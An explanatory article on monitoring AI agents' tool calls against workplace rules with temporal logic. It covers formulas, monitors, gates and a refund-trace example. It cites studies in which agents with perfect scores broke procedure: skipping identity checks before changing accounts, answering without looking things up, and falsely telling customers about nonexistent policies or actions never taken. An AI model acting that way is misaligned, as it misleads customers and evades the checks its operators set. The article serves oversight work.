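# Monitoring AI agents' compliance with workplace rules using temporal logic

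## Agent traces, workplace rules and temporal logic

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by calling outside functions, such as a database search, a payment or an email, and reading the results. Companies give such agents procedural rules, for example to check who the customer is before opening an order or to get a manager to approve a large refund. Because the agent acts through function calls, and software can log every call, a second program, the monitor, can compare the log with the rules. This kind of checking is called runtime verification. Temporal logic, a branch of formal logic that describes the order of events, provides a precise language for the rules.

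### What an agent's trace contains

A tool call is a request by an agent to run an outside function, with a name and arguments. The call `refund(c7,o41,620)`, for example, has a payment system return $620 to customer c7 for order o41. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe a loop in which the model issues a call, uses the tool's output in its reasoning, and repeats until the task is complete. The model's reasoning affects the outside world only through these calls, which is why most monitors concentrate on them.

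An event is one recorded step of this work, with its data and, if the log keeps it, its time. A trace is the ordered list of events from one or more sessions. Researchers differ on what a trace should include. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) includes user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's internal reasoning. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each call's name, arguments, result and position in the sequence, but not its clock time. With such a trace, a monitor can check whether one call came before another, but not whether a confirmation went out within a day.

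In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) gives every event an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and its data. Ferrando distinguishes attempted calls from completed ones. If a gate rejects a refund, the attempt belongs in the audit history even though no money moved. Ferrando also cautions that a model's statement that a manager has approved something is not evidence that a manager did.

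Raw logs rarely use the vocabulary of the rules, so logged calls have to be translated into the events the rules mention. This step is the event mapping. Kekatos and colleagues give a small example in which the log contains four calls, named `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. Their program drops the first two, which only read data, and turns the others into an approval event followed by a destructive event. A rule that requires approval before destruction then applies to just these two events. If the mapping mislabels a call, the verdict can be wrong even when the formula is right.

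### Right results from broken procedures

Most agent benchmarks score the end state, such as whether the database holds the right values or the answer is correct. Two runs can therefore earn the same score even if the agent worked very differently in each. Elkoussy and Perez give an example in which an agent answers a question about a code repository. In one run, it searches, opens the file and answers correctly from what it found. In the other, it gives the identical answer without looking anything up. The second answer relies on the model's memory, so it would be wrong, without warning, if the file differed from that memory. On Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

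Customer service gives closer evidence. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) used a language model to grade runs from a benchmark of simulated airline, retail and telecom support against the agent's own instructions. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. This figure overstates the severity of the problem, because by far the most common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but which rarely hurts anyone. Some breaches across all the study's runs, whatever their score, were more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the Claude result shows that a run can earn a perfect outcome score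 and still break the agent's procedure.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 and found that 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the domain. Their grader was also a language model, but they checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and upheld about 94% of them. In the airline runs, only a quarter to a third of the errors were actions that broke policy. Most of the others were false statements to the customer, such as a nonexistent policy, an invented price or a claim to have done something the agent had not done. A monitor that reads only tool calls might catch the actions but cannot catch the false statements, so the overall percentages overstate what it could detect.

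Even within that first group, checking each call separately is often not enough. Kekatos and colleagues write that a transfer is dangerous because of where its payee came from, and a deletion because no one approved it. Whether the call `refund(c7,o41,620)` was permitted depends on what happened earlier and, for some rules, on what happens afterwards.

### Runtime verification

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Here, a monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and gives a verdict, based on the events so far, on whether a formula is violated, satisfied or still undecided. Runtime verification examines the one execution that took place, whereas model checking, the older technique from which it grew, examines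 every possible execution of a mathematical model of the system.

Runtime verification has a large practical advantage over model checking for agents built on language models. Model checking needs a faithful model of the system before anyone runs it, and nobody can write one for an agent whose LLM determines each next step. Runtime verification works on black boxes, as Leucker and Schallhart note. However, a clean verdict covers only the run that produced the trace, and the next run may go differently.

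A monitor can work online, alongside the agent, or offline, on a stored log. Offline checking suits audits and comparisons between models, but it comes too late to stop a violation. Strictly speaking, runtime verification only detects violations. Blocking a call is a further step that requires the monitor to see the call before the tool runs. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that researchers disagree on the difference between "runtime verification" and "runtime monitoring", and that some reserve the second term for systems that intervene.

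### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas out of event names, the connectives NOT, AND, OR and → ("if … then"), and a few operators that refer to other positions in the trace. Suppose an agent edits a shared document and its trace has five events: `open`, `edit`, `edit`, `save`, `close`. A formula is true or false at each of the five positions. The formula `save`, with no operator, is true only at position 4.

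Four operators look forward:

- `ALWAYS p`: p is true now and at every later position.
- `EVENTUALLY p`: p is true now or at some later position.
- `p UNTIL q`: q is true now or at some later position, and p is true at every position from now up to, but not including, that one.
- `NEXT p`: there is a next position, and p is true there.

Three look back:

- `ONCE p`: p is true now or was true at some earlier position.
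- `p SINCE q`: q is true now or was true at some earlier position, and p has been true at every position after that one, up to and including now.
- `PREVIOUS p`: there is a previous position, and p was true there.

Over the finished document trace they come out as follows, with a dash for false.

| Formula | 1 `open` | 2 `edit` | 3 `edit` | 4 `save` | 5 `close` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ALWAYS (NOT edit)` | – | – | – | true | true |
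| `EVENTUALLY save` | true | true | true | true | – |
| `edit UNTIL save` | – | true | true | true | – |
| `NEXT save` | – | – | true | – | – |
| `ONCE save` | – | – | – | true | true |
| `(NOT save) SINCE edit` | – | true | true | – | – |
| `PREVIOUS edit` | – | – | true | true | – |

The SINCE row is true at exactly the positions where the document has unsaved changes. With it one can write a rule that many offices would recognise, never to close a document with unsaved changes:

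`ALWAYS (close → NOT ((NOT save) SINCE edit))`

The formula applies at position 1, and the ALWAYS at the front extends it to every later position. This trace complies, but the formula would be false if the agent had closed the document before saving it.

NEXT and PREVIOUS move by one event, regardless of how much time passes between events. If an engineer starts logging an extra kind of event, the truth value of a formula with NEXT can change even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

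A monitor does not have to keep the whole trace in order to evaluate such formulas. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, build theirs on two equations:

`ALWAYS p = p AND NEXT (ALWAYS p)`

`EVENTUALLY p = p OR NEXT (EVENTUALLY p)`

Each equation splits a formula into a part about the current event and a part about the rest of the trace. The monitor evaluates the first part immediately and carries the second forward. For example, the rule `ALWAYS (edit → EVENTUALLY save)` means that a save must follow every edit. At position 1 no save is due, so the monitor carries forward only the rule. At position 2 an edit occurs, so the monitor carries forward both the rule and `EVENTUALLY save`. The second edit adds nothing because the monitor is already carrying `EVENTUALLY save`. The save at position 4 satisfies that formula, and only the rule remains.

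LTL describes only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time windows. If time is measured in hours, `EVENTUALLY[0,24] confirm` means that a confirmation occurs within the next 24 hours. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables for people, records and amounts, which are needed for rules that mention "that order" or "the same customer".

### Violated, satisfied, undecided

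The table above treats the trace as finished. A monitor running alongside the agent has only the events so far, and Leucker and Schallhart describe three possible results. The formula is violated if no continuation of the trace could make it true, satisfied if every continuation would make it true, and undecided otherwise.

On the document trace, `EVENTUALLY save` is undecided for the first three events and satisfied from the fourth, whatever the agent does later. A single deletion would permanently violate `ALWAYS (NOT delete)`, but without one the formula stays undecided as long as more events can arrive. The formula `(NOT edit) UNTIL open` means no edits before the document is open. An edit as the first event would have violated it, but this trace satisfies it because `open` came first. Some formulas stay undecided however long the trace grows.

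Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor with only two verdicts misleads its users, since it would have to report "true" for a rule that the next event might break. The undecided verdict goes away only when somebody declares the trace finished. LTLf, the version of LTL for finished traces, then applies. Barringer and colleagues show that an outstanding EVENTUALLY then counts as false, because the required event never happened, and an outstanding ALWAYS counts as true. The end of a benchmark task is easy to declare, but for a support agent that works through a queue month after month, somebody has to choose where the trace ends, and different choices can produce different verdicts on the same events.

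### A short history

Pnueli (1977) brought temporal logic into computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, to define correctness for programs that are not supposed to stop, such as operating systems. The paper uses the notions of invariance, where a condition always holds, and eventuality, where one event eventually follows another, as when a system grants every request. It mentions the question of how soon the second event must follow but does not pursue it. In *Temporal Logic*, Leslie Lamport recalls expecting "yet another of the useless formalisms" but going to a Stanford seminar on it anyway. By the early 2000s, runtime verification, which checks programs as they run, had its own workshops and a commercial tool, Temporal Rover, and Barringer and colleagues listed half a dozen competing logics for it. Meanwhile, specialists in business processes were comparing event logs with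 workflow models. In 2007 the DECLARE framework replaced the flowchart with a set of temporal constraints over finite traces, an approach that Elkoussy and Perez name as the direct model for their own. Monitors for LLM agents came much later. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) added temporal assertions to a three-agent weather demonstration. Ten runs with a strong model passed every assertion, while ten runs with a much smaller model in two of the agents produced occasional failures, mostly calls or handovers out of order. Several more monitors followed in 2026, including *MENTOR*, which blocks calls that break linear temporal logic (LTL) requirements and prevents a run from ending while duties remain open. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules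 on agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of work.

### The refund example

An online shop has an agent that answers customers, opens their orders and pays refunds. The shop's handbook contains seven rules.

- **R1.** Verify a customer before opening their order.
- **R2.** A refund above $500 needs a manager's earlier approval for that order.
- **R3.** Confirm every refund within 24 hours.
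- **R4.** Every complaint is eventually answered.
- **R5.** No customer is refunded more than $1,000 in any 30 days.
- **R6.** Refunds go only to the original payment method or a gift card.
- **R7.** Hand over to a person when the customer seems distressed.

In the trace below, times are in hours from the first event and amounts are in dollars. The letters c, o, m and k stand for customers, orders, managers and complaints.

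| Time | Event | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| @0 | `verify(c7)` | The agent verifies customer c7 |
| @1 | `open(c7,o41)` | The agent opens c7's order o41 |
| @2 | `approve(m3,o41)` | Manager m3 approves a refund for o41 |
| @3 | `refund(c7,o41,620)` | The agent refunds c7 $620 for o41 |
| @4 | `complaint(c9,k1)` | Customer c9 makes complaint k1 |
| @5 | `open(c9,o58)` | The agent opens c9's order o58 |
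| @6 | `refund(c9,o58,700)` | The agent refunds c9 $700 for o58 |
| @10 | `refund(c7,o42,450)` | The agent refunds c7 $450 for order o42 |
| @20 | `confirm(c7,o41)` | The agent confirms the o41 refund to c7 |
| @31 | `close(o58)` | The agent closes order o58 |

Every event is a completed step that the shop's own systems logged. The approval system, not the agent, recorded the approval at hour 2. The log stops at hour 31, and no entry marks the end of the agent's work.

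The trace has only ten events, so readers can check by hand which of the seven rules the agent broke. For each rule, they can note whether it is violated, satisfied or undecided at hour 31, and which event settled it. If the trace doesn't settle it, they can note what else it would have to contain.

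## Writing ordering rules and conditional permissions

R1 concerns the order of two kinds of event: verification has to come before opening. Ignoring for now which customer and which order are involved, an author could write it as

`((NOT open) UNTIL verify) OR ALWAYS (NOT open)`

The first half covers traces in which a verification occurs and the agent opens no order before it. The second half covers traces in which the agent never opens an order. These also comply, but without the second half, the monitor would report a breach at the end of every session with neither a verification nor an opened order. This combination is common enough to have a name, weak until. `p WEAK UNTIL q` is shorthand for `(p UNTIL q) OR ALWAYS p`, so R1 becomes `(NOT open) WEAK UNTIL verify`.

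### Patterns and scopes

Most rule writers can take such formulas from a catalogue instead of inventing them. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, lists recurring kinds of rule and gives a formula for each in several logics. Four of the patterns cover most ordering rules.

| Pattern | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | `ALWAYS (NOT p)` | Never delete a customer's record |
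| Existence | p happens at least once | `EVENTUALLY p` | Write a summary of the session |
| Precedence | p happens only after s | `(NOT p) WEAK UNTIL s` | R1 |
| Response | s follows every p | `ALWAYS (p → EVENTUALLY s)` | R4 |

Dwyer and colleagues tested how well the catalogue covered rules used in practice by collecting 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and their own students. They matched 511 of them (92%) to a pattern. Response accounted for 245, universality (a condition that holds throughout) for 119, absence for 85 and precedence for only 26. The 92% is somewhat generous, because the team did the matching themselves, included matches to new variants that they then added to the catalogue, and classified about ten faulty formulas by what their writers had evidently meant. The survey is good evidence that people reuse a few kinds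 of rule, but its frequencies probably do not carry over to handbooks, because the specifications came from hardware, communication protocols, avionics and similar fields. Precedence was rare in the survey, for example, but two of the shop's seven rules (R1 and R2) are precedence rules.

One confirmation can satisfy the response formula `ALWAYS (refund → EVENTUALLY confirm)` for any number of earlier refunds, because the formula does not pair refunds with confirmations. The shop's trace contains three refunds and then a single confirmation at hour 20, which satisfies the formula for all three.

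Many rules apply only to a stretch of the trace, which Dwyer and colleagues call a scope. Their five scopes are the whole trace, before r, after q, between q and r, and after q until r. The last two look alike but behave differently in a monitor. Suppose the shop freezes refunds during a fraud review, which starts with the event `review` and ends with `release`. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the catalogue's page of LTL formulas, offers both of these:

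- Between: `ALWAYS ((review AND NOT release AND EVENTUALLY release) → ((NOT refund) UNTIL release))`
- After–until: `ALWAYS ((review AND NOT release) → ((NOT refund) WEAK UNTIL release))`

The "between" formula applies only to reviews that end. If the agent pays a refund during a review, the monitor cannot report a violation until `release` arrives, and if the review never ends, there is no violation. The "after–until" formula is violated as soon as the refund occurs, so it is the only one of the two that works for a freeze meant to keep money from leaving.

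The rule from the document example, never to close a document with unsaved changes, is existence with a scope, because it requires a save between an edit and the next close. Around 80% of the surveyed specifications applied to the whole trace, so rule writers from the fields where the catalogue originated may have little practice with scopes. Office rules that mention a case, a shift or a review will often need them.

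The DECLARE framework for business processes covers much of the same ground with its templates. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists its precedence template with the same formula as R1 above. Several other templates have no entry of their own among Dwyer's patterns:

- Responded existence, `EVENTUALLY a → EVENTUALLY b`: if a occurs, b must also occur, before or after it. A rule that every refund session needs a case note, written at any time, has this form.
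- Not co-existence, `EVENTUALLY a → NOT EVENTUALLY b`: a and b never occur in the same trace.
- Succession, which *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) defines as response and precedence together: b follows every a, and no b comes before the first a.
- Alternate precedence: every b needs its own a, with no other b in between. An approval that covers one refund only is a typical case.

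An extension called Branched DECLARE lets a template's parameter stand for several events joined by OR (*From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, 2025). A shop that accepts either a password or a texted code can then keep R1 as one rule.

Templates are worth testing before use. *Time to Reason* gives chain precedence, in which a comes immediately before every b, as `ALWAYS (NEXT b → a)`. This formula misses a violation when b is the first event in the trace, because there is no earlier position where `NEXT b` could be true. If a rule requires an approval immediately before each refund, the formula would not flag an agent that begins its session with a refund. The formula `ALWAYS (b → PREVIOUS a)` catches this violation.

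### The past form

R1 also has a past form:

`ALWAYS (open → ONCE verify)`

The two versions of R1 are true of exactly the same traces, and a breach shows at the same event in both. The past form is easier to read, and the gap widens as rules get more complicated. Havelund and Roşu (2003), in *Efficient monitoring of safety properties*, take the requirement that a request precede every response. In future form it becomes: it is not the case that there is no request until there is a response and no request. They note that past-time formulas can be exponentially shorter than their future-time equivalents. Alternate precedence shows the difference on a small scale. In past form, the rule that each refund needs its own approval is

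`ALWAYS (refund → PREVIOUS ((NOT refund) SINCE approve))`

In future form it takes two parts, one for the first refund and another that starts the precedence rule afresh after every refund.

The past form also suits a check made before a call runs. Elkoussy and Perez's gate appends the proposed call to the trace so far, evaluates the rules on the result, and lets the call run only if no rule is definitively violated. In `open → ONCE verify`, the call is on the left of the arrow and a condition on the history is on the right. When the agent proposes to open an order, every event relevant to the condition has already happened, so the gate can determine whether the condition holds. It can't do this for a formula with EVENTUALLY, and Elkoussy and Perez postpone those rules to the end of the run.

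Rule writers lose little by using this style for rules that a gate has to enforce. Rosu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, shows that a property is a safety property exactly when it requires some condition on the events so far to hold at every point. Any safety rule can therefore take the form of ALWAYS followed by a condition on the past, although LTL cannot express every such condition.

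### Checking past formulas event by event

In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu turn a past formula into a short loop. This works because each past operator depends only on the current event and on values from one event earlier.

1. List every subformula, from event names up to the whole formula inside the outer ALWAYS.
2. Keep two bits for each subformula: `pre`, its value at the last event, and `now`, its value at the current one. Before the first event, set every `pre` bit to 0.
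3. When an event arrives, compute the `now` bits from the smallest subformulas upwards. An event name gets 1 if it matches the event. NOT, AND, OR and → combine `now` bits in the usual way. The temporal operators follow three rules:
   - `now[ONCE p] = now[p] OR pre[ONCE p]`
   - `now[p SINCE q] = now[q] OR (now[p] AND pre[p SINCE q])`
   - `now[PREVIOUS p] = pre[p]`
4. If the bit for the whole formula is 0, report a violation. Then copy `now` over `pre` and wait for the next event.

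The outer ALWAYS needs no bit of its own, because the loop repeats the check at every event.

The table shows the loop running on the first six events of the shop's trace, for R1 and for the rule that each refund needs its own approval. The second rule is not in the handbook, but it uses both SINCE and PREVIOUS. S stands for `(NOT refund) SINCE approve`.

| Subformula | 1 `verify` | 2 `open` | 3 `approve` | 4 `refund` | 5 `complaint` | 6 `open` |
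|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ONCE verify` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `open → ONCE verify` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `NOT refund` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `S` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `PREVIOUS S` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `refund → PREVIOUS S` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At event 3, the approval sets S to 1. Event 4 is a refund, and it passes because `PREVIOUS S` is 1. That refund also makes `NOT refund` false, which resets S to 0 and uses up the approval. Event 7 is another refund, but `PREVIOUS S` is now 0, so the monitor reports a violation.

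Event 6 is more troubling because R1 passes even though the agent opens an order belonging to c9, whom it never verified. The bit for `ONCE verify` has been 1 since the agent verified c7, and the formula doesn't distinguish between customers. Detecting this breach requires a formula with a variable for the customer.

For a trace of n events and a formula with m subformulas, the loop takes time proportional to n × m, and its memory use does not grow with the length of the trace. Havelund and Roşu reduce the memory to one stored bit per temporal operator, since the other bits can be recomputed at each event. R1 needs one bit, and so does the approval rule, because its SINCE and PREVIOUS operators both use the old value of S.

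Havelund and Roşu assume that the system was already in its first state before monitoring began, so `PREVIOUS p` has the same value as `p` at the first event. This suits a continuing condition such as "the gate is up" but not a momentary event such as a refund. A session that opened with one refund would then set off an alarm under a rule against two refunds in a row. Starting the `pre` bits at 0 avoids this. A gate that checks an agent's calls has to compute the `now` bits for each proposed call, but it should copy them over `pre` only if the call goes ahead. Otherwise a refund that the gate blocks for an unrelated reason would still use up the manager's approval.

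### Compiling a formula into an automaton

The other standard way to build a monitor is to translate the formula in advance into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and exactly one next state for each event. R1 needs three states. The machine starts in "unverified". From there, `verify` leads to "verified", `open` leads to "violated", and any other event changes nothing. The machine never leaves "verified" or "violated". A finished trace complies if it ends in "unverified" or "verified", the accepting states.

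Without its data, R4 is `ALWAYS (complaint → EVENTUALLY answer)`. Its monitor needs two states, "nothing owed" and "answer owed", and only the first is accepting. A monitor's verdict depends on which states it can still reach. The formula is permanently violated if none of them is accepting and permanently satisfied if all of them are. Xiao and colleagues split the undecided cases in two, according to whether the trace would comply if it stopped now. While a complaint is unanswered, R4 is temporarily violated, but a later answer can still repair the violation.

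Some tools drop part of the formula when they translate it into a monitor. Spot, a temporal logic and automata library, can build a monitor for "after a press, red until green". According to its documentation, a system that stayed red forever would never trigger a violation. The monitor in effect checks WEAK UNTIL, because no finite stretch of red proves that green will never come.

*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, describes the three steps of the general translation from LTLf and the size of the automaton after each. The first step produces an alternating automaton, which is about as large as the formula and can require several of its states to accept the rest of the trace at once. The second step removes these joint requirements, and the third removes the remaining choices. Each of these two steps can make the automaton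 exponentially larger. Five states can become 2^5, or 32, after the second step, and the bound after the third is 2^32, or over four billion.

A formula that uses only past operators requires one exponential step instead of two. It is evaluated backwards from the end of the trace, so De Giacomo and colleagues replace each past operator with its future counterpart and build the alternating automaton for the reversed trace. A known construction then reverses the direction and makes the automaton deterministic in a single exponential step, turning five states into at most 32.

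Past and future formulas can express the same rules over finished traces, but Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) point out in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* that conversion in either direction makes some formulas at least exponentially longer. When a rule is shorter in past form, rule writers can avoid this growth by writing it that way from the start.

These are worst cases, and typical handbook rules, such as R1 and R4, produce tiny automata. In practice, size becomes a problem when many rules are compiled as one formula. Twenty unrelated response rules have two states each, but a single automaton for all twenty has to track every combination, about a million states. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by running a separate checker for each rule, with the small drawback that separate checkers can miss conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule requires an answer to every complaint and another forbids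 answers once the agent has closed the case. After a complaint and then a closure, no continuation can satisfy both rules, yet each checker still reports "undecided".

The bit loop avoids large automata in a different way. To check whether the tenth most recent event was a refund, the loop stores ten bits, while a deterministic automaton needs more than a thousand states, one for each pattern of refunds and non-refunds in the last ten events.

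### Permissions, exceptions and revocation

R1 forbids opening an order unless the agent has verified the customer. The prohibition and its condition form one rule, which becomes one formula. Handbooks also contain permissions that are stated separately from the prohibitions they relax. One page might forbid exporting customer data, while another, written by a different department, allows exports that the legal team has cleared. Taken literally, the first page becomes `ALWAYS (NOT export)`, which every cleared export violates. The second page yields no formula of its own because an agent cannot breach a permission, even by never exporting anything.

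The permission matters only through the prohibition that it overrides. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, gives a mechanical way to combine them: rewrite the prohibition as an "if … then" rule, and add the negation of the permission's condition to the "if" part. For the export rule, this gives "if legal has not cleared it, do not export", or in past form

`ALWAYS (export → ONCE legal_ok)`

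The resulting formula looks just like R1, and a monitor treats the two alike. People who maintain the rules should still distinguish them, because if the legal team withdraws its page, the complete ban comes back into force, and somebody has to remember that this formula depended on that page. A permission also gives the agent's users grounds to complain when a gate blocks a cleared export, which is an error even though the agent broke no rule.

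With more than one exception, the order of priority decides the formula. Suppose the handbook also says that nobody exports data during a security incident, and that an export ordered by a regulator must always be possible. Let `cleared`, `incident` and `ordered` stand for conditions on the past, for example `(NOT incident_end) SINCE incident_start` for an incident in progress. If the regulator's order outranks the incident rule, and the incident rule outranks legal clearance, the formula is

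`ALWAYS (export → (ordered OR (cleared AND NOT incident)))`

If legal clearance outranked the incident rule instead, the right-hand side would simplify to `ordered OR cleared`, and the incident rule would have no effect. The sentences "legal may clear exports" and "no exports during an incident" are consistent with either priority, so whoever writes the monitor has to ask whoever owns the rules which one is meant.

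ONCE is the wrong operator for a permission that someone can withdraw. After an approval and its revocation, `ONCE approve` is still true and always will be. SINCE gives the intended meaning:

`ALWAYS (refund → ((NOT revoke) SINCE approve))`

A refund now needs an earlier approval that has not been revoked since. A new approval restores the permission, and a revocation after the refund does not make the refund a breach. Havelund and Roşu found such conditions common in monitoring and added an operator for them. The operator, written `[approve, revoke)`, is true if an approval has occurred and no revocation has occurred at that moment or since. It differs from the SINCE version only if a single event can count as both an approval and a revocation.

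Separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both approve a payment and make it, is a use for DECLARE's not co-existence template. For one employee and one payment, let `a_approves` and `a_pays` be that employee's two actions. A gate needs the past form, and in both directions, since either action may come first:

`ALWAYS (a_pays → NOT ONCE a_approves) AND ALWAYS (a_approves → NOT ONCE a_pays)`

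If the formula were not restricted to one payment, it would bar anyone who had ever approved a refund from paying any other refund. Real monitors therefore need variables for the person and the payment here too.

### Duties after a breach

Some duties begin only when somebody has broken another rule. A shop might add that if a refund goes out without approval, the agent must report it to the finance team:

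`ALWAYS ((refund AND NOT ONCE approve) → EVENTUALLY report)`

The left side of the rule must specify the breach, a refund without approval. With `refund` alone there, the agent would also have to report approved refunds. Governatori makes the same point about a privacy law under which destroying illegally collected data excuses the collection. A careless formalisation of that law would require an organisation to destroy data it had collected lawfully and might be under orders to keep.

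The reporting formula is dangerous on its own. By ordinary logic it is equivalent to

`ALWAYS (refund → (ONCE approve OR EVENTUALLY report))`

which treats reporting as an alternative to approval. An agent that never asked a manager for anything and reported every refund would pass. The distinction between a repair and an exception lies outside this formula. To preserve it, the author has to keep the original rule, `ALWAYS (refund → ONCE approve)`, as a separate formula with its own verdict. A trace that violates the original rule but satisfies the reporting rule is then a repaired breach, and a trace that violates both is an unrepaired one. A gate should enforce the original rule, because a promise of a later report is no reason to let the refund through.

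Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) make a related distinction for permissions. A rule book that both permits and forbids a trip to Paris contains a conflict that someone has to resolve. There is no conflict if the rule book forbids the trip but permits anyone who goes anyway to travel by air, and the permission to fly does not make the trip acceptable.

### Does temporal logic misrepresent norms?

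Governatori argues that LTL might be unsuitable for norms altogether. The argument is based on a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections. The first makes it illegal to collect personal information without a court order. The second excuses illegal collection if the information is destroyed before anyone accesses it. The third makes it illegal to collect medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

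Suppose an organisation with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information. But the organisation never had permission for that collection, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them agreed with this conclusion.

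To write the act in LTL, Governatori represents a prohibition as "always not". Logicians usually define a permission as the absence of a prohibition, and the negation of "always not" is "eventually", so "permitted" becomes EVENTUALLY. With the exceptions merged in, the act turns into four formulas. The first means that without a court order, either nobody collects personal information or a later destruction makes up for it. The others are:

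- `court → EVENTUALLY personal`
- `ALWAYS (NOT personal) → ALWAYS (NOT medical)`
- `EVENTUALLY personal → EVENTUALLY medical`

The organisation's conduct satisfies all four formulas. The destruction satisfies the first. The second does not apply because there is no court order, and the third does not apply because the organisation did collect personal information. The fourth is true because it collected both kinds. The formulas therefore classify the conduct as legal, although the lawyers called it illegal.

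Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation. That an act is permitted does not mean that it will eventually happen, and the third formula fails for a similar reason, since it tests whether anyone collected personal information and not whether anyone was allowed to. They then write the act in standard LTL without any symbol for permission. A run breaks the law if it satisfies

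`EVENTUALLY ((NOT court) AND (medical OR (personal AND NOT EVENTUALLY destroy)))`

A second formula describes the fully compliant runs, and a third describes the runs whose breaches were all repaired. Every possible run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The organisation's conduct counts as a violation because it collected medical information without a court order.

This reply refutes the claim that LTL cannot represent such norms. Governatori had already conceded this, writing that the example counts against only one particular formalisation and that the paradox also arises in standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation and permission. Governatori still argues that anyone can describe the legal runs after working out which they are, but that by then a person has done all the legal reasoning and the check is uninformative. The second half of this argument is weak for monitoring,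 because Alechina and colleagues wrote their formulas from the text of the act rather than from a list of approved runs, and the formulas classify traces that nobody had seen at the time.

The act makes one permission depend on another, and LTL cannot express that dependence. Alechina and colleagues replaced "permitted to collect personal information" with the condition that grants the permission, a court order. If the legislature later allowed collection with the person's consent, someone would have to notice that the rule on medical information had also changed, even though its wording stayed the same. Using a named condition in every rule, such as `may_collect` for "court order or consent", reduces the risk of missing such a change, but a person still has to work out what belongs in the definition.

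The same mistake is easy to make when writing rules for a shop's agent. Suppose an agent permitted to open an order may also read the delivery address. The formula `ALWAYS (read_address → ONCE open)` is wrong because it tests whether the agent opened the order, not whether it was allowed to. An agent would pass even if it skipped verification before opening the order and reading the address. The correct formula tests for verification, which is the source of the permission: `ALWAYS (read_address → ONCE verify)`.

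## Writing deadlines and expiry periods

R1 depends only on which event came first. R3, which requires a confirmation within 24 hours of every refund, also depends on how far apart two events are, so its formula needs a time window. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019), in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, credit MTL, the logic with such windows, to a 1990 paper by Koymans. Basin, Bhatt and colleagues, in *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring*, define the windows over events with whole-number timestamps:

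- `EVENTUALLY[a,b] p`: p is true at this event or a later one, between a and b time units from now.
- `ONCE[a,b] p`: p is true at this event or an earlier one, between a and b time units ago.

UNTIL and SINCE take a window [a,b] in the same way. The window includes both endpoints, and b can be infinite. Events can share a timestamp, but their order in the log still matters. If a log records only whole hours and a confirmation appears one line above its refund with the same hour, `EVENTUALLY[0,24] confirm` misses the confirmation when checked at the refund, because it covers only that line and later ones.

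### A duty with a deadline

R3 is a response rule with a window:

`ALWAYS (refund → EVENTUALLY[0,24] confirm)`

As with the response formula without a window, the confirmation at hour 20 counts for all three refunds, although it concerned only order o41. Matching each confirmation to its own order requires variables. Without them, we can check the three orders one at a time, ignoring confirmations for other orders.

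At each new event, the monitor shortens the window by the time since the previous event. `EVENTUALLY[0,24] confirm` is true at an event if that event is a confirmation, or if the next event comes d hours later, d is at most 24, and `EVENTUALLY[0,24−d] confirm` is true at that next event. The table shows the hours left for each refund.

| Order | @3 | @6 | @10 | @20 | @31 | R3 at hour 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
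| o41 | 24 | 21 | 17 | confirmed | | satisfied |
| o58 | | 24 | 20 | 10 | overdue | violated |
| o42 | | | 24 | 14 | 3 | undecided |

The agent confirmed the o41 refund after 17 hours, seven hours before the deadline. The deadline for o58 passed at hour 30, but no event arrived then. A monitor that runs only when an event arrives detects the missed deadline at hour 31, because 11 hours have passed since its previous step and only 10 were left. The agent can still confirm the o42 refund until hour 34, but one late refund is enough to violate R3 as a whole.

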